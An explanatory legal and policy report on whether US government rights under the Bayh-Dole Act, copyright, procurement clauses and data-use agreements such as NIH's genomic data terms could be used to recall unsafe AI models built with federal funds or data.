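# Government-Retained Rights in AI Models Built on Public Data as a Tool for Safety Recalls

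## What retained rights are and what a recall has to do

When the United States government pays for research, or lets outsiders work with data it has collected, it often keeps some legal rights in the results. A retained right is any such right in an invention, a dataset or a model that someone else owns or operates. Congress wrote the best-known of these rights into the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, whose purpose was to get federally funded inventions into use. AI developers now train models with federal money and on federal data. If one of those models turned out to be dangerous, an agency might want a recall, meaning an order to stop distributing the model and to repair, replace or retrieve the copies already in use. Whether retained rights could support such an order depends on what each right permits and on how a model gets from the organisation that trained it to the machines that run it.

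### From base model to copy

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the model runs using its weights and its architecture (how the nodes are connected). Both can be stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

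The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the developer produces a base model by feeding the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In fine-tuning, someone trains the existing model further on a narrower set of data, such as a large collection of radiological images, to make it better at one kind of work. This needs far less computing power, and is often done by people who didn't build the base model. The resulting fine-tune has its own weights but keeps much of what the base model learned, and may keep its defects too. Developers can also merge the weights of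 several models, or train a new model on another model's outputs. Fine-tunes, merged models and models trained on outputs are all derivative models.

How a recall proceeds depends on how the model was released. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests over the internet, so the developer can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once. It can also leave the weights alone and fix the surrounding system, for instance by adding a filter that blocks harmful requests. With open weights, the developer publishes the files, and anyone who downloads them has a complete working model. They can run it offline, fine-tune it, leave out the filters and upload the result under another name, all without contacting the developer.

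Open-weight models therefore have "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced open-weight AI, puts it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after an open release as irreversible. Its research priorities include tools to trace where harmful models in circulation came from. A developer can also take a middle course and give the weights to named partners under a contract. The number of copies then stays small, and the developer knows, at least at the start, who has them.

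### Three situations behind one phrase

Public data is data the government holds, collects or pays for, whether it publishes it openly or releases it under access terms. People say a model was "built on public data" in three different situations, and the government's legal position differs in each.

In the simplest case, a developer trains on material that the government has published for anyone to use. Works of the US government have no copyright protection in the United States. The GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a study of march-in rights by Congress's audit office, carries the usual notice of this and allows readers to reproduce the whole document without permission, though images or other material in it may belong to someone else. A developer who trains on such a document needs no licence and signs no agreement, so the government has no contract to enforce if the model later proves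 unsafe.

Other data come with access terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds human genomic data that researchers may use only after applying and accepting a data-use agreement. The NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extends that agreement to generative models by treating a model that an approved user develops from the data, including its parameters, as a "Data Derivative". The user may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it when the project closes. NIH imposed these rules because a model might disclose the genomic data, and describes them as interim until it issues fuller guidance. The rules don't address whether the model behaves safely, but a requirement to give up model weights is closer to a recall than any term attached to openly published data.

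In the remaining situation, a developer builds a model with federal money. The government's claim then comes from the funding agreement, and the training data may be entirely private. According to figures GAO cites, federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in fiscal year 2023, including about $42 billion to universities and other higher education and $17 billion to businesses. Bayh-Dole rights attach only to a subject invention, meaning one that the recipient conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement.

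A single model can involve several of these situations at once. Suppose a university team downloads a company's open-weight base model and uses a federal grant to fine-tune it on controlled genomic data. The government has contractual rights over the fine-tuned model through the data terms, and perhaps a patent right in any method the team invented. Neither gives it rights over the company's base model, which may be the source of the defect.

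### The Genesis Mission

These distinctions mainly interested specialists until 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which brought all three situations into one programme. The order launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort under the Department of Energy to train scientific AI models on federal scientific datasets, which the order calls the world's largest collection of their kind. The department is to run a platform that combines its supercomputers with open, federally curated and proprietary data, and to bring in universities and companies as partners.

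The order left the Department of Energy to decide who would own the results. It told the Secretary of Energy to develop standard agreements for data use and model sharing, and to set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the partners create. It also required vetting of users, cybersecurity standards and compliance with export controls, which mostly limit who gets access and what they may take out. The order contains no procedure for withdrawing a model after release.

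Lawyers saw the gap within weeks. In *Genesis Mission*, an article for the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, Sheppeard (2025) raised three hard questions: who owns a derivative model, who may license a fine-tune, and who controls a model that learned from federal data. Sheppeard expected the department's standard agreements to settle them in practice. In *White House Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025), Morgan Lewis advised company lawyers that data-use agreements must define "derivative model rights" and limits on redistribution. Both firms were writing for companies worried about their own property. Neither discussed recalls, but an agency that wanted a fine-tune fixed would have to order whoever controls it to fix it.

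Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that an executive order cannot create new legal authority, so the department has to work with the powers it already had. They think federal rules can clearly govern federally funded research, but they are much less sure that the rules cover a private scientist who combines a federal model or dataset with independent laboratory work. They also warn that AI platforms built outside federal systems may escape federal oversight altogether.

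The programme has still grown quickly. By October 2026 it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours to help with grid planning. An undetected fault in a model used this way could affect the reliability of the power supply.

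### Four kinds of retained right

Three of the four rights that matter for a recall come from the Bayh-Dole Act, and the fourth comes from contract.

The government-use licence permanently lets the government use a funded invention, or have someone use it on the government's behalf, without paying royalties. The U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, the section of the Act that divides rights between the agency and the recipient, bars the agency from transferring this licence and the owner from revoking it.

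March-in is the funding agency's power to make the owner of a funded patent license it to someone else, or to grant that licence itself if the owner refuses. The agency must first find that one of four statutory grounds applies, one of which concerns unmet health or safety needs.

Title reversion is the transfer of ownership to the government after the recipient breaches a condition. The agency may take title if the recipient does not disclose the invention, does not elect to keep it or does not apply for a patent in time.

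Conditions on data access are the terms a user accepts in exchange for data, like NIH's rule against passing on models.

These rights differ most in whether they let the government use something or let it stop others from using it. A patent lets its owner stop others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024), the owner has the exclusive right to make, use, sell and import the invention for about 20 years, and anyone else in the United States needs a licence, or permission, to do so. A licensee may do what the licence permits but has no say over what the owner or other licensees do.

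The government-use licence only permits the government to use a funded invention. It doesn't stop a company from selling a dangerous model that embodies the invention, or oblige the owner to hand over any weights. A supplier to the government cannot count on the licence for protection either. Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reports that Moderna tried to escape a patent suit over Covid vaccines by citing Northwestern University's licence to the federal government, Moderna's customer, and failed.

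March-in also grants permission to use the patent, this time to a third party, without taking it away from anyone who already has it. That could help if the patent were the only thing stopping a second company from offering a repaired version, but the faulty version would stay on the market.

Title reversion gives the government the right to exclude, but the breaches that trigger it concern disclosing the invention, electing title and filing for a patent. A recipient that meets those requirements on time can release a hazardous model without risking its title on those grounds.

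Data-access conditions are the only kind of retained right that can operate as a prohibition from the first day. An agency can set any conditions users will accept, including a duty to delete a model on request. But a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so binding a later holder of the model requires a flow-down clause, a term that each party must impose on everyone to whom it passes the work or the rights.

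### What a recall requires

For a recall to work, the agency has to learn of the defect, identify the affected models, have the authority to order action, reach the copies and be able to penalise refusal. The order can fail if any one of these is missing, however strong the others are.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act distinguishes a "withdrawal", which keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a "recall", which aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. An American recall of a model would have to do both.

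To learn of a defect, an agency needs somebody to notice it and report it. The European definitions include a post-market monitoring system, through which a provider collects and reviews experience with its product to see whether it needs correction. They also list what counts as a serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Bayh-Dole's closest equivalent is the agency's right to request periodic reports on how the owner is putting an invention to use. These reports cover commercial progress and are confidential under the U.S. Code. An agency could receive them every year and never learn of an accident. It also cannot assume that the information will arrive by another route, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models.

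To identify the affected models, the agency needs records of which models were derived from which. If the fault is in a base model, the agency must find the fine-tunes and merged models that came from it, then determine which of them still have the fault. It must also know which models it has rights in, which can be difficult to establish. Patents on funded inventions are supposed to state that the government supported the work, but GAO has found that some omit the statement or name the wrong funding agreement.

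The authority for a recall has to cover both the defect and the remedy. A power to order a licence does not include a power to order a repair, and a right in one patented training method may not extend to the finished model. If retained rights help with recalls at all, they help most with this requirement.

Reaching every copy is straightforward for a hosted model, because one operator controls the servers. With open weights, the agency may face an unknown number of holders, many of them abroad or anonymous. The European definitions also leave it unclear how far a recall would extend to a hobbyist with a downloaded model. They describe a recall in terms of systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

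Penalising refusal means making an owner worse off for ignoring the order than for obeying it. Under march-in, if an owner will not grant a licence, the agency can grant it instead, but this does not punish the refusal. An agency can also stop paying a grant or close an account on a data platform. Such threats matter to a laboratory that expects to apply again next year, but very little to a company that already has its model and needs nothing more from the government.

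## What the Bayh-Dole Act lets the government order

Congress wrote the Bayh-Dole Act for universities, other nonprofits and small businesses. Many AI developers are none of these, but section 210 of the patent title of the U.S. Code requires every federal funding agreement, including one with a large company, to contain the government-use licence and the march-in power. An agency that helps pay for an AI invention can therefore expect to hold both. Under the Act, anyone who receives research money through such an agreement is a "contractor", even if the money came as a grant.

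### A licence for the government itself

The government-use licence in section 202 of title 35 of the U.S. Code applies worldwide and covers an agency's contractors as well as its own staff. Suppose an agency uses a government-funded model to read chest scans and finds that it misses one type of tumour. The agency can hire another firm to build a corrected model with the patented method, and the patent owner cannot stop the work. The licence covers only the invention, so the firm would still have to find its own training data and produce its own weights.

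The government could do almost as much without Bayh-Dole. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains that another statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, covers government use of any US patent, whoever paid for the research. The patent owner can sue for compensation but cannot get an injunction, a court order to stop the use. The Bayh-Dole licence therefore mainly saves an agency money when it repairs its own systems. Neither provision affects copies that other people run.

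### Four grounds for march-in

*March-in rights*, section 203 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, lists four grounds on which an agency may have an invention licensed to someone else. Each requires the agency to find that action is necessary.

| Ground | What the agency must find | Does section 203 delay the licence during an appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-use | The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application, or is not expected to do so within a reasonable time | Yes |
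| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy health or safety needs | No |
| Public use | The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy requirements for public use in federal regulations | Yes |
| US manufacture | An exclusive licensee has not made, or has broken, a required agreement to manufacture in the United States | No |

The non-use ground depends on the meaning of "practical application". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms*, which implements the Act, defines the term as manufacturing a product, using a process or operating a system under conditions that show the invention is in use. Those conditions must also show that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms", as far as the law permits.

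An unsafe model can easily pass this test. If thousands of hospitals use it at a fair price, it has reached practical application, even though its wide use is what worries the agency. The non-use ground could also work against a recall, because a developer that withdraws a funded model stops putting the invention to use, and a competitor could then ask the agency for a licence. If a regulator had ordered the withdrawal, the developer could reply that the definition requires public availability only as far as the law allows. If the developer had acted on its own judgment, it would have to show that it was taking effective steps towards a safe version.

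The public-use ground is more closely linked to safety, but it depends on another regulation. Suppose a regulator required electric grid operators to run a particular patented monitor alongside their AI models. If the owner could not supply enough monitors, the funding agency could license more suppliers. The duty to use the monitor would come from the regulator's powers, and march-in would only prevent a shortage.

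On any of the four grounds, the agency can order the contractor, an exclusive licensee or anyone who has acquired the patent to license it on reasonable terms to a "responsible applicant". The licence can be exclusive or nonexclusive and can be limited to a single field of use. The patent stays in force. The Congressional Research Service presumes that its owner could still enforce it against anyone without a march-in licence, and that the new licensee would pay royalties. The agency can use this remedy only if a suitable firm applies for a licence.

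### Health or safety needs

The wording of the health-or-safety ground fits a shortage much better than a hazard, although the ground sounds like a recall power. It refers to needs that an owner and its licensees could "satisfy", as a drug company satisfies patients' need for a drug. The Kennedy administration's 1963 patent policy, which the Congressional Research Service calls a prelude to march-in, supports this reading because it let the government require a licence where necessary "to fulfill health needs".

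A more recent federal proposal would widen the grounds for march-in, but only to cover prices. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, asked for comments on a draft guide to march-in decisions in its *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023). According to Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Framework Would Expand US Government's Discretion to March In* (2023), agencies would ask whether an owner was exploiting a health or safety need to charge an "extreme and unjustified" price. Mondaq's *Federal Government Releases Proposed Guidance for Exercising March-In Rights* describes one scenario from the draft, in which the price of face masks rises 400% during an outbreak of respiratory disease. NIST had still not made the draft final when the law firm Jones Day discussed it in *Unintended Consequences*.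 If agencies adopted the draft, it would help people who could not afford a product but not people harmed by one.

This ground might cover the chest-scan model, since patients need accurate readings and the owner is not supplying them. If the patent is what prevents a competitor from selling a corrected model, the agency has a respectable case for march-in, which could let the competitor enter the market. Even then, hospitals could keep using the faulty model, and nobody would have to tell them about the fault.

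Licensing is a much worse fit for a model that gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. The public needs fewer copies in circulation, and licensing another supplier would add more. An agency could hardly find that such a licence was necessary to meet a safety need.

The agency could probably write safety conditions into the licence, since the terms only have to be reasonable under the circumstances. It might require the new licensee to test before release or to fix reported faults. Those conditions would not bind the original developer, whose model caused the trouble.

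### From first notice to last appeal

An agency cannot begin a march-in with an order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of march-in rights* sets out the steps it must follow:

1. The agency tells the contractor in writing what it has learned and asks for an informal consultation. If the contractor does not respond within 30 days, the agency may go ahead. If they do consult, the agency has 120 days to open a proceeding or drop the matter.
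2. To open a proceeding, the agency sends a formal notice with the facts it relies on and the fields of use in which it may require a licence.
3. The contractor has 30 days to object. If it raises a genuine dispute over important facts, the agency must arrange fact-finding, where the contractor should have the chance to bring a lawyer, present witnesses and confront those of the agency.
4. Both sides have 30 days to submit written arguments on the findings, and the contractor may ask for a hearing.
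5. The head of the agency, or a delegate, decides within 90 days of the fact-finding or the hearing, whichever ends later. If the agency misses this deadline, the proceeding ends and it can never march in on the same facts and reasons.

A contractor that uses all three of its 30-day periods adds 90 days to a disputed case, and the fact-finding has no deadline. The procedure does not authorize the agency to suspend distribution of a product while it decides.

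An owner who loses has 60 days to petition the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews the agency's record and may affirm, reverse or change the decision, or send it back. Under section 203, decisions based on non-use or public use cannot take effect until all appeals are over. That rule does not cover decisions based on health or safety, so on the statute alone, an agency could put a health-or-safety licence into effect while the owner was still in court.

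The regulation removes this advantage. As of July 2026, it suspends every decision unfavourable to the contractor until appeals are exhausted, with no exception for health or safety. An agency that wants to act quickly might argue that the regulation goes further than Congress intended. The owner would reply that Congress required a delay in two cases without forbidding it in the others, and that agencies have to follow their own rules. The owner probably has the stronger argument. The Commerce Department could resolve the dispute by amending the regulation, since 35 U.S.C. 206 lets it write the rules after public comment.

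A march-in licence could be delayed until the Supreme Court rules. The law professors Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, find such delays "at odds with the time-sensitive nature" of the interests that march-in is meant to protect. They were writing about medical research, but delay could be an even greater problem with an open-weight model, because people can copy it around the world in an afternoon.

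### Recall by patent suit

The Act might still support a recall indirectly. A patent lets its holder stop others from using the invention, so an agency could try to get the patent to someone who would enforce it against the unsafe model.

Section 203 expressly allows exclusive licences, and an exclusive licensee can often sue infringers. An agency might arrange for a firm with a good safety record to receive the exclusive licence, then rely on it to sue anyone who distributed the unsafe version, perhaps even the original developer.

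This plan has several weaknesses. The agency would have to show that removing the existing supplier was necessary to satisfy a need, which is plausible only if the product is worse than nothing. Existing licensees already have permission to use the invention, and section 203 neither lets the agency cancel that permission nor mentions enforcement. Section 207, which covers inventions the government owns, does let an agency give its licensee the right to enforce the patent, so an owner would argue that Congress deliberately left that right out of march-in. Even if the agency overcame these problems, its licensee would be a private company that could settle the case for royalties and leave the model on sale.

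Title reversion gives the government a better position, because it would own the patent. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Campbell Plastics Engineering & Mfg., Inc. v. Brownlee* (2004). In 1992 Campbell Plastics, a small company, agreed to develop parts of a protective mask for Army aircrews. It sent the Army many drawings and progress reports showing that it was joining parts by sonic welding. Its contract required it to report inventions on a particular form, but it wrote on the forms it submitted that there were none. The company applied for a patent on the welded mask in October 1997. After the patent issued in 1999, the Army demanded title.

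Campbell Plastics argued that the Army had known about the invention and had suffered no harm. The court ruled for the Army, holding that scattered drawings and reports did not replace the required form and that the government did not have to show harm before taking title. The court would overturn the Army's decision to take title only for an abuse of discretion, which depends on factors such as whether the official acted in bad faith or had a reasonable basis in the contract.

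An agency that wanted a model withdrawn could use this ruling to look for a missed disclosure and take the patent without proving that the model was dangerous. The current standard clause sets no deadline for the agency to demand the patent. AI researchers often publish a paper and code as soon as a method works, and after *Campbell Plastics* a developer could not safely rely on either as its disclosure to the agency. Once the agency owned the patent, it could license it under section 209 of title 35 of the U.S. Code on whatever terms it considered appropriate, which could include safety tests and a duty to withdraw faulty versions.

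Even so, the agency can act only on certain kinds of lapse. The standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations gives a contractor two months to disclose an invention after the inventor reports it in writing to the contractor's patent staff. If the inventor never reports it, the two months never start. Meanwhile, publication starts a one-year period for filing a US patent application. If that period ends without a filing, there is no patent for the government to take, and anyone may use the method.

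The clause leaves a contractor that loses title with a free, nonexclusive licence to use the invention, unless it failed to disclose the invention in time. A contractor that disclosed promptly but forgot to file for a patent would lose ownership and could still lawfully distribute the model. The agency may later revoke the licence to help an exclusive licensee bring the invention into use, but not in a field where the contractor already offers it to the public.

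The Supreme Court set a further limit in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche* (2011), holding that the Act applies to an invention only once the contractor has acquired it. Mark Holodniy, a Stanford researcher, had agreed to assign his inventions to the university. While learning a laboratory technique at a company called Cetus, he signed another document that immediately assigned to Cetus any inventions he made there. His work led to patents on a way of measuring HIV in blood, and NIH had paid for some of the related research at Stanford. The university argued that the Act had therefore given it Holodniy's rights automatically. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because an invention belongs first to its inventor.

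Many AI researchers split their time between a university and a company. If one of them has already assigned an invention to the company, the government has no Bayh-Dole rights in the company's share, even if a federal grant paid for the work. Contractors can avoid this problem by obtaining assignments from their employees, which the Supreme Court noted they generally do.

An agency can also secure title in advance. The Court contrasted Bayh-Dole with statutes that make the United States the original owner of certain inventions made under NASA and Department of Energy contracts. Bayh-Dole overrides those statutes for nonprofits and small businesses, so they matter mainly for large companies. For nonprofits and small businesses, section 202 lets a funding agreement restrict the contractor's right to title in "exceptional circumstances" if the agency explains why this would better serve the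 Act's purposes. An agency could use this exception for a hazardous model only if it foresaw the hazard when it wrote the agreement, and the contractor could appeal.

Even if the government held title to a patent, proving infringement would not automatically entitle it to an injunction. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner must also show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. Danger to the public would help the government meet the public-interest requirement, but an agency that sells no competing product would struggle to show that the infringement, rather than the model's defect, had injured it.

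An injunction would also fall short of a recall. It would mostly bind the people the government had sued, so if the model's weights were open, the government would have to find and sue the people who held copies. A US patent does not cover what people do abroad. The developer could also retrain the model by another method and reproduce the defect. Even a developer that obeyed the injunction would have no duty under patent law to repair old copies or warn their users.

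### When a model is a subject invention

All of these powers require a subject invention, and the regulations define an invention as something that "is or may be patentable". Patents are available for new and useful processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, but courts exclude abstract ideas, including mathematics. Under *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and the claim must add an inventive concept.

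Some training methods pass this test. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a review panel at the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew an eligibility rejection of a DeepMind application for a method that helps a model learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. The panel regarded the method as an improvement in how the model itself works. The office made the decision binding on its examiners, though courts need not follow it. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule events and television broadcasts. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable without an improvement to the machine learning itself. Many fine-tunes apply a standard method to new data.

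Weights are even less likely to be patentable, since they are only numbers. In *Digitech Image Technologies v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the Federal Circuit held that data without physical form fits none of the patentable categories. A developer can instead claim a computer that runs a certain kind of network, but that claim has to pass the *Alice* test too.

Who infringes a patent depends on what it covers. Training a model with a patented method infringes the patent, but someone who downloads and runs the finished weights is not using the method. Patent law extends some process patents to the resulting products, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited this to physical goods and excluded information. A developer would argue that weights are information. A patent on the way a model runs, such as a new architecture, would be much more useful to an agency. It could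 cover every running copy in the country, including many fine-tunes, because a fine-tune usually keeps the architecture of its base model.

The same gap weakens march-in. A march-in licensee would get permission to use a patented method but not the weights, code or training data, so it would have to build its own model. It might also need licenses to the contractor's other patents. Section 202 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code bars agencies from including a power to require those licenses in a funding agreement unless the agency head personally approves it and justifies it in writing.

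The invention must also come from federally funded work. Partial funding is enough, even if the federal and private money are kept in separate accounts. A company's own idea becomes a subject invention if the company first makes it work under a federal agreement. But the Code of Federal Regulations excludes inventions from a separate, privately funded project outside the planned federal work, even if the project is closely related and draws on the same knowledge. For example, if a laboratory buys an instrument with federal money and later uses it in privately funded research, that use does not make the resulting inventions subject inventions. The same would presumably apply to a cluster of AI chips.

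Using government facilities does not count as funding either. The government gains no rights under the Act when a company trains a model on a national laboratory's supercomputer with the normal technical help, even if the company uses the machine for free. 35 U.S.C. § 212 also excludes fellowships, training grants and other awards made mainly for education. The government would therefore have no rights in a training method invented by a doctoral student on a federal fellowship, unless a research grant also supported the work.

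Training a model on public data does not by itself bring it under the Act. The Act covers inventions made under a funding agreement, which is a contract, grant or cooperative agreement for research that the government at least partly pays for. A developer who downloads a federal dataset and trains on it with private money has made no such agreement, so Bayh-Dole gives the government no rights in the model, however much it depends on the data. Any control would have to come from copyright or from the terms on which the agency released the data.

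## Whether rights in public data reach the model trained on it

Outside the patent system, the government's rights in data come mainly from copyright and contract. Copyright gives it very little control over data that its own staff produce, because section 105 of title 17 of the U.S. Code denies US copyright to works that federal officers and employees prepare as part of their duties. The government can still own a copyright that someone else transfers to it.

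Much federal data would fall outside copyright no matter who made it, because it consists of facts. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts, but a developer who trains on a million temperature readings is using the readings themselves. The European Union gives those who invest in a database a separate 15-year right to prevent wholesale extraction of its contents. Congress has never passed an equivalent, though it has made a small exception for NIST, whose parent department may claim copyright in certain reference data, such as carefully checked measurements of material properties.

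Congress has also largely prevented agencies from imposing terms of use in place of the missing copyright. Under 44 U.S.C. 3506, an agency may not restrict how the public uses, resells or passes on public information unless a statute specifically allows it. The OPEN Government Data Act of 2018 also requires agencies to publish their public data under open licences, which permit copying and adaptation. If a federal data portal carried a notice requiring developers to withdraw any model trained on its files when the agency asked, the notice would probably be unenforceable.

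### Data the government pays for

Grant recipients and contractors are not federal employees, so they can own copyright in what they write or code with federal money. The government keeps rights in their work by regulation, and the terms depend on whether the money came as a grant or a contract.

Under 2 CFR 200.315, a grant recipient may claim copyright in a work it develops under the award. The agency keeps a royalty-free, nonexclusive and irrevocable right to reproduce, publish or use the work for federal purposes, and to let others do so on its behalf. This is the copyright version of the government-use licence, and like the patent version, it does not let the agency stop the owner from distributing the work.

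The same regulation separately lets the government obtain and use the data produced under an award. This right does not depend on authorship, so it could matter more for models, whose weights may have no copyright at all. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that copyright requires a human author, and a training run sets the weights automatically. The regulation does not mention weights. If they count as data, an agency could demand a copy of a university's fine-tune and test it for faults, but it still could not order the university to take the model down.

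Contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. Its standard clause, 52.227-14, defines data as recorded information in any form, including software, which is probably broad enough to cover model weights. The government receives "unlimited rights" in data that a contractor first produces under the contract, so it may copy, modify, disclose and publish them for any purpose. If the contractor claims copyright in software, however, the government's licence does not cover distributing it to the public. Unlimited rights are only permissions, and the clause generally leaves the contractor free to use and publish the data as well, subject to export controls, security rules and any special terms in the contract.

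An agency that wants a say over release has to choose a different clause before work starts. Under FAR 52.227-17, which covers "special works", the contractor may not use, release or publish data first produced under the contract without the contracting officer's written permission. The officer can also require the contractor to assign its copyright to the government. The agency could therefore veto publication of a model built under such a contract, but the veto binds the contractor and would do little about copies that strangers had already downloaded. These clauses may change, since the FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes the regulation, has proposed twelve rules that would together rework the entire FAR.

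### Whether weights copy their training data

Some government-funded data is copyrighted, such as a university's annotated textbook or a contractor's collection of photographs. If the weights of a model trained on such data were an infringing copy, the copyright owner could ask a federal court to order them destroyed under 17 U.S.C. 503. The government might be that owner if it had taken an assignment of the copyright.

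In a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office saw a strong argument that copying a model's weights also copies any work the model has memorised. A model has memorised a work if it can reproduce a substantial part of it without the user supplying the text. The office did not think it mattered that nobody can read the work in the weights, since the same is true of a compressed file. It added that people who later copy the weights could infringe even if they had no part in the training, which would extend an owner's claim to people who download open weights. The report does not bind courts, and its reasoning applies only to memorised works.

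American judges have disagreed about whether a model can itself infringe. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria in 2023 dismissed the theory that a language model was an adaptation of the books used to train it, calling the theory nonsensical. In 2024, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, Judge William Orrick of the same court let artists pursue a claim that an image model contained their works in mathematical form. Both judges ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations, before any trial of the technical facts.

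Even a model that contains copies may be lawful, because fair use allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 Chhabria found that Meta's training on books was fair use, and Judge William Alsup ruled the same way on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Chhabria stressed that the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and thought other authors might do better. An agency would have trouble showing market harm for data it gives away.

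Two European courts took up the question of weights a week apart in November 2025 and came to opposite results.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty abandoned its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the UK. It kept a claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an infringing copy. It held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not, because they did not store Getty's photographs and never had. In December 2025 the court gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

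In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT largely reproduced in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a reproduction, even though they were stored only as values spread across the network. The court thought Germany's exception for text and data mining covered copying works for analysis but not keeping them in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop. OpenAI disputed the decision, which was still open to appeal.

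The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Getty argued that making the model would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made it in the UK, not that the weights stored its pictures. In the other case, GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics nearly word for word. A court that followed the Copyright Office might well have agreed with both results.

Rights in public data give a government little control over a model trained on scientific data. Even if a model memorised a gene sequence or a year of sensor readings perfectly, it would have memorised facts, which copyright does not protect. If it memorised protected expression, a copyright claim would concern only the memorised works, not whether the model is dangerous. The developer could retrain without those works, just as it could retrain without a patented method, and the model could remain as dangerous as before.

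### NIH's terms for genomic data

The parties to a contract can avoid arguing over what weights contain by agreeing in advance on what the contract covers. NIH has taken this approach furthest, with its controlled-access genomic data.

Under NIH's 2025 notice, NOT-OD-25-081, the data-use agreement that a researcher's institution signs covers models trained on the data as well as the data itself, so the researcher may share a model only with collaborators who have their own approval. Posting the weights online, or giving them to a company without approval, breaches the agreement. NIH might have to prove that the researcher trained the model on its data, but it does not have to prove that the model memorised anyone's genome.

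When the project closes, the user must destroy the dataset and its derivatives, including copies in cloud storage. The general agreement exempts data that an institution must keep under the law or its own retention policy, but users may not keep the models under the notice.

The sanctions are administrative. Users must report unauthorised releases, and NIH can suspend or end their access to the data. Compliance with NIH's genomic data policy is also a condition of its grants, so a funded researcher who breaks the rules can lose grant money.

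These terms meet several of the requirements for a recall. NIH knows who the users are, the agreement covers the weights, and the user has already promised to delete them. But the agreement requires deletion when the project ends, not when someone discovers a dangerous fault. NIH could add that requirement to future agreements.

A leak is harder to address. If an approved user posts a model publicly, the people who download it have not signed NIH's agreement, and NIH has no copyright in the underlying genetic facts to assert against them. NIH could discipline the user and ask the hosting site for help, but it could not use the agreement to make those people delete the file.

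### The GSA clause and who owns a fine-tune

Agencies can also set terms when they buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, first circulated a standard AI clause in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Under the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001, the vendor keeps the underlying system and its base models, and the government owns every "Custom Development". The term covers changes made specifically for the government under the contract, including those that result from training or fine-tuning.

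Under this draft, ownership of a fine-tuned model depends on the contract, regardless of where the training data came from. If a software company downloads files from a federal website and fine-tunes a model on them for private customers, the clause gives the government no rights in the model. If an agency hires the same company to fine-tune a model for agency staff, the agency owns the result.

For that fine-tune, the March draft supplied most of what a recall needs:

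- The vendor could use the fine-tune only to perform the contract, unless the contracting officer agreed otherwise in writing.
- At the end of the contract, the vendor had to delete it from all its systems, along with backups and derivatives, and certify the deletion.
- The government could run its own automated tests for safety and other qualities at any time.
- The vendor had to report any change that materially weakened safety guardrails within seven days of identifying it.
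- The government could suspend its use of the system until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the clause would also override the vendor's commercial terms, even those the government had already accepted.

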